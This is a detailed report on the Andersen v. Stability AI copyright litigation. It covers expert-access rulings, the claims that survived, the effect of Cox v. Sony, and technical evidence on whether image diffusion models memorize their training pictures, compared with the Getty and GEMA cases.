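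The artists answered that Zhao was an academic who relied on research grants and did not compete for customers. They said the code and training data would not help his research, because he could not tell from them whether a company had detected Nightshade pictures or found a defense. Zhao declared that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially complete and agreed not to use confidential information outside the case. The artists also argued that his tools harm only companies that take artists' work without permission. Cisneros called this argument premature because the central issue in the case was whether the companies had wrongly taken the work.

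She ruled for the companies on July 14, in the court's *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025). She found that Zhao was "in functional competition" with them because he develops tools that make models like theirs less reliable. She accepted that Glaze and Nightshade were finished, but he had not agreed to stop making similar tools during the case. She was concerned that even an honest researcher cannot entirely separate what he learns in a lawsuit from what he knows when he returns to his own work.

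After finding a risk, Cisneros would let Zhao see the material only if he had "unique knowledge" of AI image generation. She agreed that few qualified people work outside the companies' direct competitors. But the companies had pointed to papers on text-to-image generation with hundreds of authors, and to Emily Wenger, a former student of Zhao's. A court had just approved Wenger as an expert in the copyright case against Google, over Google's objection. The artists had also weakened their argument by describing Zhao as "one of the preeminent researchers" in the field, which implied that there were others.

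The finding of risk is the stronger half of the ruling, because Zhao kept working on data-poisoning tools after finishing Glaze and Nightshade. In a later brief, the companies pointed out that he had co-written a paper on another such tool, Hemlock, and planned to release it for artists to use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stability AI defendants oppose Andersen's attempt to reverse ruling* (2025) dates the paper to June 27, between the hearing and Cisneros's decision.

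The demand for unique knowledge is harder to defend. The companies were supposed to prove that the risk outweighed the artists' need, but hardly any expert could show unique knowledge in a field with hundreds of published authors. Counting authors also doesn't show how many are independent, free of similar objections and willing to testify against AI companies. Wenger is an imperfect example because Cisneros declined to say whether she would let Wenger see these companies' material.

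The artists asked Orrick to reverse Cisneros's ruling. He refused on August 29, in the court's *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025), finding nothing in it that was "clearly erroneous" or contrary to law. He acknowledged that no earlier case addressed the same situation and that Cisneros had expanded the idea of a competitor to include an academic. But he thought the possible harm was obvious, even though the companies had offered no sworn statements to prove it.

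Orrick did not disqualify Zhao, who can still testify and help the artists in other ways as long as he does not see material the companies have properly marked as highly confidential. He can explain how diffusion models work and what published research has found about them, and he can experiment on models that anyone can download, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. But he cannot look for a plaintiff's picture in confidential training data or trace it through a company's source code.

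The artists need another expert for that work. They reported trouble finding one, which fits their earlier claim that the pool of experts was small, though they had an obvious interest in stressing the difficulty.

In the opening reports, an expert who has studied the confidential material could try to connect registered pictures to particular models. Reports based only on public models would be much less useful against Midjourney, which does not let outsiders download its models.

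## Which claims survived and what the artists must prove

The experts must show different things for different claims. Training data and source code matter to the copyright claims, while the claims over Midjourney's list of artists' names depend mostly on what buyers would think.

Orrick has ruled twice on which claims the artists may pursue. Both rulings were on motions to dismiss, so the surviving claims are plausible but not yet proved.

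| Claim | October 30, 2023 | August 12, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement by Stability AI | Survived, for Andersen only | Survived |
| Direct infringement by Midjourney and DeviantArt | Dismissed, but the artists could try again | Survived |
| Direct infringement by Runway AI | Not yet in the case | Survived |
| Liability for infringement by users | Vicarious infringement claims dismissed, but the artists could try again | Induced infringement claims against Stability AI and Runway survived |
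| Use of artists' names and distinctive looks | Right of publicity claims dismissed, but the artists could try again | Lanham Act claims against Midjourney survived |
| Removal of copyright information | Dismissed, but the artists could try again | Dismissed for good |
| Breach of contract by DeviantArt | Dismissed, but the artists could try again | Dismissed for good |
| Unjust enrichment | Not yet in the case | Dismissed, with one last chance to amend |

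### Why almost everything fell in October 2023

Two of the three original plaintiffs, McKernan and Ortiz, could not bring copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures. At the July 2023 hearing, their lawyers said the two were not suing for copyright infringement. In its October 2023 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently dismissed their copyright claims. Ortiz brought an individual claim against Runway a month later, presumably because she had registered a picture by then.

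Andersen had registered 16 collections, and Orrick limited her claim to those. The companies wanted her to name each registered picture she thought they had used. She had instead searched for her name on haveibeentrained.com, a site for looking up pictures in training data, and said the results included registered works of hers. Orrick accepted this, reasoning that if LAION had scraped five billion images, it was plausible that they included all her registered work on the web. Cleary Gottlieb (2023), Midjourney's law firm, pointed out in a commentary on the ruling that Andersen might still fail to prove this.

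Stability AI disputed Andersen's account of the training but accepted that a judge could not settle the facts on a motion to dismiss. The claims against DeviantArt and Midjourney had less factual support. The artists said that many of the training pictures came from DeviantArt's website, but that did not mean DeviantArt had copied them. They offered almost no facts about how Midjourney trained its product beyond Holz's remark about scraping the internet. Orrick told them to say whether they were suing Midjourney over its own training, its use of Stable Diffusion, or both.

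Orrick also found the artists' account of the model confusing. They said Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of the training pictures, but they also described it as a set of mathematical methods that could reconstruct them. The companies replied that nobody could fit five billion pictures into a working program. Orrick did not decide who was right, but he told the artists to define "compressed copies" and support the term with facts.

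The artists' broadest claim was that every picture the generators produce is an infringing derivative work, because it is made entirely from what the system took from the training pictures. Orrick thought it implausible that every training picture was under copyright, and he doubted that a picture could infringe without resembling the original. Courts usually require "substantial similarity", which the Ninth Circuit tests by comparing specific expressive elements and then considering an ordinary observer's impression. The artists had weakened their own case by conceding in the complaint that outputs were unlikely to be "a close match" for any training picture.

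Orrick wrote that he was "not convinced" the claim could survive without some similarity, and he let the artists try again. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, a law firm's summary, describes this more firmly, as a holding that the similarity requirement applies equally to AI.

The remaining claims failed because they lacked detail. A company is liable for vicarious infringement if it profited from someone else's copying and could have controlled it, but the artists had not identified any infringing copies made by users. They also said the companies had exploited their names in advertising, but gave no example involving any of the three plaintiffs.

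A week later, Stability AI's lawyer asked which theories of direct infringement remained in the case. According to the minutes of the November 7, 2023 conference in *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*, Orrick declined to rule on the separate theories but agreed that parts of his order showed how hard they would be to prove.

### What the artists added

The artists' next complaint dealt with each company separately, as Orrick had asked. They now alleged that Midjourney had trained its own models on both LAION lists, and they explained how a trained model might keep and reuse pictures. They cited academic papers in which researchers had got Stable Diffusion to reproduce some of its training images, and quoted Mostaque's claim that the model's file, only two gigabytes in size, could "recreate" any picture from a collection of 100,000 gigabytes.

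Some of the plaintiffs' works in the exhibits had no valid registration. Orrick let the artists use even those works as evidence that the products could recreate what the companies had trained them on.

The artists had added seven plaintiffs and several claims without asking permission, and Stability AI and DeviantArt objected. Orrick agreed that the artists should have asked but said he would have allowed the additions anyway.

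### Copying in training

To prove direct infringement, an artist must show that they own a valid copyright in a picture and that the company copied protected expression from it without permission. Downloading a picture copies all of it, so for this claim the artist doesn't need to show that the generator's output looks similar. If the artist proves the copying, the company's main defense will be fair use.

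The training claims against Stability AI and Runway concern pictures from LAION-5B. The two counts against Midjourney cover models including version 1, allegedly trained on LAION-400M, and version 5.2, allegedly trained on LAION-5B. In the second round, neither Stability AI nor Runway asked Orrick to dismiss the training claim.

Midjourney argued that each artist had to identify the registered works it had actually used. It also argued that a picture in an artist's manner might come from training on unregistered works, or share only features that copyright doesn't protect. In its August 2024 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the artists did not need that much detail at this stage, given the size of the LAION lists. It said the artists were using the generated pictures to make their account of the training believable, and did not have to prove infringement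 with them.

Orrick's reasoning will not be enough at trial, where the artists must do more than show that a picture is on a LAION list. Each artist will need a file, log or witness that connects a registered picture to the company. This is still the artists' best claim, because it concerns an ordinary kind of copying and Midjourney has admitted using both lists to prepare training data.

### The model and distribution theories

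The artists argue that the finished model is itself a copy or derivative work of their pictures (the model theory) and that distributing it amounts to distributing the pictures (the distribution theory). These theories would make the companies liable for copies that still exist and that they still offer, long after training ended.

The Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object that holds a work stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. A file of numbers on a disk can qualify, as a digital photograph does. So the artists must prove that a model holds protected expression from a particular registered picture and that someone can get it out, not just that the model learned something from the picture.

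Runway said the artists had misread the academic papers and had not identified any generated picture substantially similar to a registered one. It also suggested that, because the software was open source, the artists should be able to point to where their pictures were stored. The artists replied that the "open source" label was misleading because not everyone could inspect important parts of the models, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

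Orrick let both theories continue. He wrote that a model might contain pictures as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", and that the change of medium did not defeat the claim. A film is still the same film on videotape or videodisc. He also distinguished *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which another judge in the same court had refused to treat a language model as an adaptation of the books in its training data. Orrick thought image generators were different enough from language models to need their own evidence.

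His analogy solves only part of the problem, because a videotape plainly holds the film, while the two sides dispute how much of any one picture Stable Diffusion holds. In August 2024 Orrick called the ordinary similarity cases the companies cited "unhelpful", because the artists alleged that the models used their works both in training and in operation. But he added that similarity might still be a hurdle for some theories, depending on what the models can produce.

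The distribution theory cannot succeed without the model theory, because a company that distributes a model distributes the artists' pictures only if the model contains them. The distribution theory fits Stability AI and Runway, which published models for anyone to download, better than it fits Midjourney, which does not release its models and sends users only the finished pictures. Midjourney can therefore argue that it distributed no model. Orrick allowed the theory against Midjourney anyway, and said he might later make the artists choose between overlapping theories.

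### DeviantArt and the new allegations of February 2026

The artists had not accused DeviantArt of any training, so their 2023 copyright claim against it depended entirely on the model theory. Under that theory, Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained their works, and DeviantArt copied those works by putting the model into DreamUp.

DeviantArt argued that this reasoning would make the millions of people who had downloaded the model infringers. The artists also had not attached a DreamUp picture that resembled their work. Orrick allowed the claim because the versions of Stable Diffusion were trained and worked in similar ways, so evidence about one made the allegations about another plausible. He left open whether the differences would matter once he had seen the evidence. He didn't really address the argument about the millions of users, which may come up again. If the model is an infringing copy,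 a private person who downloads it also makes a copy, though that person might have a better fair use defense than a company selling subscriptions.

The artists tried to strengthen their position with the third amended complaint. McKool Smith, a law firm that tracks AI cases, reported that the proposed changes concerned direct infringement by several defendants and that Orrick would hear the artists' request on February 25, 2026. On February 27, MLex reported that the artists had filed the complaint, which also covers more product "pipelines", the steps that lead from a collection of pictures to a finished product.

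The important new allegation against DeviantArt is that it used Zhang's registered works itself. If she can prove that, DeviantArt could no longer argue that it had only adopted somebody else's model, and she could win against it even if Stable Diffusion contains no copies.

The effect on Midjourney is smaller because it already faced a training claim. A broader complaint also gives the artists more to prove, since for each added dataset they must find a registered picture in it and connect that picture to a product.

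### Induced infringement by Stability AI and Runway

Induced infringement concerns what other people do with Stable Diffusion. The artists must prove that someone else infringed a registered work, and that the company distributed the model to encourage infringement. The Supreme Court set this standard in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. The standard requires a clear statement or other active steps to encourage infringement.

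To show infringement by other people, the artists can argue either that anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion copies the pictures inside it, or that users infringe when they generate pictures too close to the originals.

Stability AI said the first version was the distribution theory under another name. It said the second failed because the artists had not shown that the company tried to promote infringement. It also argued that Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses. Makers of products with substantial lawful uses have relied on this argument since 1984, when the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable merely for selling video recorders that some buyers used to infringe.

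Orrick thought the comparison with video recorders did not fit. A video recorder comes without any films in it, but the artists alleged that Stability AI had built its product largely from copyrighted works and that the product necessarily used them when it ran. He found it plausible that the company had designed the product to facilitate infringement. Stability AI said any reproduction of a training picture was a glitch, and Orrick left that dispute for later.

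Runway also objected that the public statements in the complaint came from Stability AI, so they did not show what Runway intended. Orrick answered that Runway had allegedly helped train Stable Diffusion and therefore knew how the model used the pictures. He found this sufficient when combined with Runway's alleged distribution and sales.

### How *Cox v. Sony* affects inducement

The Supreme Court has since made it harder to hold one party responsible for another's infringement. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

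All nine justices sided with Cox on March 25, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a company is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways, by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or that it sold a service "tailored to infringement". Such a service has no substantial lawful use. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes Thomas's statement that "mere knowledge" of how people will use a service does not show intent.

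In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) writes that the majority apparently rejected an older test that could make a company liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to ruling out other grounds for liability. She would have drawn on the general law of aiding and abetting. The artists would probably prefer her approach, but only two justices supported it.

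*Cox* helps Runway most. Orrick had inferred Runway's intent largely from what the company knew about the model and its decision to distribute it, and that evidence now looks weak. Stability AI can argue that Mostaque described what the model could do without inviting anyone to reproduce a picture. Both companies can also argue that people use Stable Diffusion to make many pictures that don't resemble any plaintiff's work.

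The artists can answer that Cox supplied internet connections, while Stability AI and Runway supplied the model that allegedly contains the pictures. If the model is a copy, everyone who downloads it makes another copy, and the companies openly encouraged downloads. That would be closer to handing out unauthorized copies than to running a network. But this answer again depends on the model theory, and the companies could still say they did not intend infringement because they believed the model was lawful.

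Without the model theory, the artists would need evidence that the companies encouraged users to reproduce protected pictures. Telling users to type in an artist's name would not be enough by itself, since a user can ask for an artist's style without copying any particular work.

Lawyers have already argued over *Cox* in another image generator suit, in which Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal accuse Midjourney of contributing to infringement by its users. Midjourney cited *Cox* in July 2026 when it asked the judge to reject that claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) says that Midjourney followed a strategy that had worked for OpenAI. In August, the studios argued that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid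 To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney replied that the encouragement must be "clear" and "affirmative", according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

Both sides there accept that deliberate encouragement can create liability, so they mainly dispute what counts as encouragement. Orrick will face much the same question in the inducement claims against Stability AI and Runway. The artists have no such claim against Midjourney.

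Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) describes a ruling after *Cox* in a music publisher's suit against Meta. The court dismissed an inducement claim because it regarded inducement as one way to prove contributory infringement, not as a separate claim. The artists also called their claim inducement, but they could probably fix that by renaming it if they have evidence of intent.

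*Cox* does not affect the direct infringement claims. It concerns liability for copying by other people, so it gives the companies no defense for pictures they downloaded themselves.

### Artistic style and the claims against Midjourney

Copyright does not protect style, because a style covers far more than the works an artist has made. Anyone may draw three-panel black-and-white comics about their own life, as Kaye does. If copyright covered that style, she could stop other people from making comics she had never thought of, and an earlier cartoonist might be able to stop her. She can protect a particular strip, including her drawing and the way she tells the story.

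This seriously limits artists whose main complaint is that a machine can imitate them. Five of them (Andersen, Brom, Kaye, Ortiz and Rutkowski) have therefore turned to trademark law, which protects buyers from confusion about who made or approved a product. Their Lanham Act claims replaced the publicity claims that Orrick dismissed in 2023. The main evidence is Holz's list of more than 4,700 names, which he called "our style list".

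To prove **false endorsement**, the artists must show that they have a protectable interest in their names and that Midjourney used those names in a way likely to make buyers think the artists had approved its product. Besides the list, they point to Midjourney's "showcase", where it published user-made pictures with some of the artists' names attached.

Midjourney said the list was neither false nor an endorsement. It pointed out that the artists did not claim its product failed to recognize the names, and that Holz had said in the same discussion that they came from Wikipedia and the card game Magic: The Gathering. Midjourney also invoked the First Amendment, which limits trademark claims over names in artistic works. Orrick would not consider the rest of the Discord conversation on a motion to dismiss. He said the evidence would show whether a reasonably careful buyer would be misled,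 and he questioned whether promoting a commercial product was artistic expression.

The artists may struggle to persuade a jury with the list alone. Someone who sees thousands of names labeled as styles will probably assume they are options to choose from. The showcase could be more useful, because it puts a name beside a picture that the artist didn't make. A survey of buyers would help show whether either misled people.

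For the trade dress claim, each artist must define a distinctive look, show that it isn't merely functional, and prove that the imitation is likely to confuse buyers. Because users type the prompts, the artists must also show that Midjourney shares control over the pictures that imitate their work.

Midjourney called the artists' descriptions far too broad. Orrick agreed that nobody owns "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", and that some of the descriptions were vague on their own. But he read them together with the example pictures, the list and the artists' account of CLIP, the part of the system that connects words with images. The artists say CLIP works as a "trade dress database" that can recall each artist's look when a user enters a name. He also found that they had plausibly alleged control, because they said users could not produce the imitations without CLIP.

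This is the weakest of the surviving claims. Orrick quoted a leading trademark treatise saying that courts have "almost uniformly" refused to protect an artist's style as a trademark. He thought the database allegation and the use of the artists' names might distinguish this case. Both may explain how Midjourney imitates an artist, but they don't establish that buyers treat the look of Brom's dark fantasy paintings as a sign that he made or approved something. Without that, the claim comes close to protecting style as a trademark.

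### The dropped claims over removed copyright information

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids removing "copyright management information", such as an artist's name, signature or copyright notice. To win, a copyright owner must show that the defendant removed it intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that this would help someone infringe or hide infringement.

The artists said the companies processed pictures during training in a way designed to remove or alter signatures, watermarks and captions. They also argued that Stability AI gave false information by claiming copyright in its model. Judge Orrick rejected the second argument in August 2024 because nobody would read a standard software license as a claim to own the artists' pictures.

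Orrick rejected the first under a rule called identicality, by which a company removes copyright information only when the information is missing from an identical copy of the work. Leaving the artist's name off a different work doesn't count as removal. He took the rule from Judge Jon Tigar's decisions in *Doe v. GitHub*, the Copilot case, which the artists' lawyers had also brought. He acknowledged that the law was unsettled and that a Texas court had gone the other way. Since the artists didn't allege that Stable Diffusion could reproduce any of their pictures exactly, he dismissed the claims for good.

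Losing the claims over removed information mattered most to artists without registered works. All ten plaintiffs had joined those claims, but only artists with registered works could sue for infringement. Ortiz and Rutkowski were among the five artists suing over Midjourney's list, but McKernan and Southworth were neither in that group nor among the six with registered works in LAION-5B. They apparently had no claim of their own left after August 2024, which probably explains why later lists of plaintiffs have only eight names.

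The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Orrick, ruled in the Copilot case on September 16, 2026. According to the court staff's summary of *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the judges affirmed the dismissal because the coding tools create new works that never contained the information, and so do not remove it from an existing copy. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the result on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that saw the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow law.

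The ruling makes it very difficult for the artists to revive any claim based on what the generators produce. But the judges declined to consider the programmers' "input" theory, about the material that went into the AI systems, because the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports. The artists' allegation about training is closer to that undecided theory, although Orrick dismissed the allegation based on the generators' outputs.

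The artists could probably ask the Ninth Circuit to consider the meaning of "remove" after a final judgment in their own case. The companies might answer that the artists gave up the issue when they withdrew the repeated claims in November 2024. Even if the court agreed with them, the artists would still have to prove that the companies knew the removal would help someone infringe.

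## Whether an image generator contains copies of its training pictures

The model and distribution theories both depend on whether protected expression from a registered picture remains in the finished model. Stability AI has fought a related case in London against the photo agency Getty Images, so a good deal of expert evidence about Stable Diffusion is public.

### How one picture passes through training

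Suppose a painting is on an artist's website and LAION-5B lists its address. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the judgment in the London case, describes how a developer would use it to train Stable Diffusion:

1. Software follows the link and downloads the painting. Stability AI told the English court that it kept its downloads in Amazon's cloud storage. **This is a complete copy**, and it lasts as long as the company keeps the file.
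2. During training, a computer retrieves the file and loads it into the memory of a graphics processor, the chip that does the calculations. **This is a temporary copy**, and the computer makes another each time the painting comes up.
3. A program called an autoencoder converts the painting into a "latent", a much smaller grid of numbers. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion uses 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. **This is arguably a copy too**, because the autoencoder can turn the latent back into a close likeness.
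4. Software adds a random amount of noise to the latent. A little noise leaves the painting recognizable, while a lot nearly wipes it out.
5. The network receives the noisy latent and the painting's caption, and predicts the noise.
6. Software compares the prediction with the real noise and slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. It saves no picture file at this step, but anything the model keeps of the painting gets in here. **This is the copy the two sides dispute.**

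The download is the easiest copy to prove. The companies could argue that the copies in a processor's memory are too brief to count, since the Copyright Act excludes reproductions of "transitory duration", but that argument wouldn't apply to files in storage. For the London trial, Stability AI agreed not to contest that it had used 17 specific Getty works to train several versions of Stable Diffusion, including 2.0 and the XL series, which are also at issue in the artists' case.

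Steps 4 to 6 take only two lines of mathematics. Call the latent z, the added noise ε and the noise level t. The noisy latent is

z_t = a_t · z + b_t · ε

where a_t shrinks and b_t grows as the noise level rises. The network, with weights θ and caption c, guesses the noise as ε_θ(z_t, t, c). Training tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

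The average covers all the training pictures, noise levels and random samples of noise.

This formula doesn't require the network to output the painting, so the companies can fairly say that it learns to remove noise. But rearranging the first line gives z = (z_t − b_t · ε) / a_t, so a network that perfectly guessed the noise in a noisy training picture would also have recovered the picture.

Bertrand and colleagues took this further in 2025 by studying the loss used in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. According to *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), they found that the exact best solution to this loss can only reproduce training samples, and concluded that a model makes new pictures because its network fails to reach that solution. A model trained this way to the mathematical optimum would therefore only copy, though real training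 may stop very far short of that.

Training usually stops short of copying a picture partly because a single picture has little influence on the network's weights. Software adjusts the weights using a small batch of pictures at a time, and the pictures in a batch often call for different changes. The weights change most consistently where many pictures call for the same change. The software uses each picture only once in each full pass through the dataset, called an epoch, unless the dataset contains duplicates.

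### About one byte per picture

According to the London judgment, anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4 as a 3.44-gigabyte file, and the parts of LAION-5B used for the various versions contain about 3 billion links in all. Dividing the file size by the number of links gives about 1.1 bytes per picture, roughly the space needed to store one letter of text. Even if a version used only a tenth of those links, it would have about 11 bytes per picture.

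The full LAION-5B collection takes up around 220 terabytes once downloaded, or about 38 kilobytes for each of its 5.85 billion pictures. That is about 64,000 times the size of the model. No known method could compress billions of different pictures that much and still recover them, so Mostaque's claim that the model could recreate any of its training pictures cannot be literally true.

But an average doesn't show how the space is divided among the pictures. If a model kept 1,000 pictures at their full downloaded size, they would take up about 38 megabytes, or 1.1% of the 3.44-gigabyte file, and the average for the other pictures would barely change. At that size, the whole file could hold about 91,000 pictures and nothing else. Copyright applies to each work separately, so one recoverable painting could matter to its artist even if the model kept nothing of the other 3 billion pictures.

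### Getting training pictures back out

Researchers say that a model has "memorized" a picture when it can reproduce that picture almost exactly. The best-known test of this on Stable Diffusion is in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). Carlini and colleagues chose the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the model's training set and generated 500 images from each picture's caption, or 175 million in total.

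A generator starts from different random noise each time, so 500 attempts should give 500 different results if it is producing new pictures. If many of them come out nearly the same, the model has probably memorized something. The researchers used software to find such clusters and compared them with the training pictures. They found 109 near-copies, including trademarked logos and photographs of identifiable people. They also recovered a few training pictures from Imagen, Google's generator.

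That is about one success for every 3,200 pictures tested, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the ones most likely to be reproduced. The rate for an ordinary picture that appears once must be far lower. But the method could only find near-identical copies that came up repeatedly in response to the original caption. It would miss a picture that needed a different prompt, and it wouldn't count an output that reproduced only one figure from a painting. So 109 is a minimum for the pictures tested, and the model could have held more.

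The same researchers trained hundreds of small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images. Diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs, an older type of image generator. Somepalli and colleagues then found that captions and prompts strongly affect how often training pictures reappear, according to *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024).

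That 2024 paper is about "personalized" models, which people make by training a downloaded generator further on a small set of pictures. Its method efficiently recovers those added pictures from models shared online. This could help the artists show that other people use Stable Diffusion to infringe, but it is little evidence of what the model contained when Stability AI or Runway released it.

### When memorization begins

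Newer experiments explain why the 2023 researchers found so few copies. A diffusion model usually learns to make new pictures first and starts repeating its training pictures only if training continues long enough. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this order even in networks large enough to memorize all their training data, and recommends stopping training early to avoid copying.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) finds that the amount of training needed before a diffusion model starts to memorize pictures grows in direct proportion to the number of pictures in its dataset. At the scale of a commercial generator, memorization would require training beyond "any reasonable budget". The paper treats the question of why such models rarely memorize as largely resolved. *Reducing Memorisation*, published three months earlier, calls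 it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalize at all. Both papers agree that more training increases memorization and more data reduces it.

Duplicated pictures are the main exception. The number of training steps before memorization starts grows in direct proportion to the size of the dataset, so if batches stay the same size, it starts after roughly the same number of passes through the data. A picture that appears 100 times gets as much exposure in one pass as a unique picture gets in 100, so the model could memorize it long before the rest. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) tested this by duplicating part of CIFAR-10. The model memorized the duplicated pictures but still produced new images based on the others.

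Larger networks memorize sooner. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) compared the loss of a model that memorizes with the loss of one that generalizes, and used the point where the two cross to predict the model size at which memorization takes over. Stable Diffusion XL's main network is about three times as large as those of earlier versions, so tests on the early versions may understate what it retains, although its developers could have offset the effect of size with better data or less repetition.

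It is less clear which unduplicated pictures are most at risk. In the London case, the parties agreed in a technical summary that the presumed main cause of memorization was duplication, in combination with "outliers", patterns that don't fit well with the rest. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), by contrast, used artificial data in which every example was unique and found that typical examples first reappeared in the output earlier than rare ones. If the same is true of real pictures, an artist's unusual painting style is no particular reason to expect that the model kept the work.

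Most of these experiments use small or artificial datasets. They are good evidence of what makes memorization more likely, but nobody can use them to count the pictures inside Stable Diffusion XL or any Midjourney model.

### "Compressed copies" or "statistical patterns"

The artists' phrase "compressed copies" is wrong as a description of all the training pictures. The storage figures rule it out, and researchers in the 2023 experiment recovered fewer than 0.1% of the pictures they tried. But the phrase is close to the truth for a small number of pictures, because a short caption repeatedly brings back nearly the same image.

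The companies' account is probably right about nearly every picture, but it is incomplete. In London, the experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to a training picture, and images derived from one in whole or in part. They also agreed that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorize individual pictures. Stability AI's argument that such outputs are glitches may bear on what it intended, but it doesn't change whether they are copies.

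The experts also agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of the training images. The artists can reasonably answer that a JPEG, the usual format for photographs on the web, doesn't either. It stores other numbers from which software rebuilds an approximation of the picture, and it is still considered a copy. But software can always rebuild the picture from a JPEG, while Stable Diffusion can reproduce only some of its training images, and perhaps only on some attempts.

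The general debate matters less to the eight artists than a test of their own registered works. Their expert could generate several hundred images from each work's caption, look for repeats among them, and count how often the work appears in the training data. Andersen's comics are good candidates for this test because people repost them widely, though a repost with altered words may not have the same effect as an exact duplicate.

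A model could also learn an element that recurs across many pictures without memorizing any one of them. Stable Diffusion could have learned Getty's watermark this way. Getty puts the same gray banner on the photographs displayed on its websites, the model had seen it on many different pictures, and Stability AI accepted that the model could generate images with it. The model might likewise draw Andersen's recurring character without holding any complete strip. Andersen would then have to show that the drawing came from a registered work and was specific enough for copyright to protect, rather than just an imitation of her style.

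If the tests recover no training pictures, the model could still contain copies, since an expert can only try so many prompts. But the artists have the burden of proof, so an inconclusive result favors the companies.

### What the English court decided in *Getty*

Getty's original case in London was much broader than the one the judge decided. Getty accused Stability AI of copying millions of photographs to train Stable Diffusion, but dropped that claim shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim over the generated images because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them.

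Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned importing and distributing an "infringing copy". The British statute defines that term to include an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model qualified because making its weights had involved copying photographs. According to the High Court of Justice, Getty did not claim that the model was a copy of the photographs or stored any of them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote that she had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of the works in the case.

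The judge rejected Getty's claim on November 4, 2025. She accepted Getty's argument that an "article" could be intangible, such as software, but held that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted in Sookman (2025), *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). An earlier English case had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy even though it held copied data for only a moment. She considered Stable Diffusion different. *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*, a commentary by the law firm Simkins, explains that exposure to the copies had altered the model's weights, but the weights never stored the visual information in the works.

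Getty did win a limited trademark ruling over watermarks generated by some early versions.

The copyright ruling could be overturned on appeal. In December 2025, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith allowed Getty to appeal, saying that the appeal had a real prospect of success on a new point of law about which reasonable lawyers could disagree. She also ordered the record to show that Getty had abandoned its training claims, so that nobody could later say she had ruled on them. The Court of Appeal heard the case on November 11 and 12, 2026, and had published no decision by December 3, according to ITBear's *Getty诉Stability AI版权案二审焦点在模型权重* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. Stability AI used the appeal to challenge the finding that an intangible model can be an "article".

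### What the Munich court decided in *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A week after Smith's ruling, a regional court in Munich appeared to reach the opposite result. GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports. OpenAI acknowledged training its models on the lyrics but denied that the models contained copies.

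GEMA's evidence was that ChatGPT supplied song lyrics when asked for them, and the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words or parts of words. For the memorized lyrics, the probability of the correct next word or part of a word was often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

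The judges held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) translates the phrase. They did not think it mattered exactly how memorization works. They also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA must identify the specific data inside the model that made up each song, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The court found separate infringements in the model and in the chatbot's answers.

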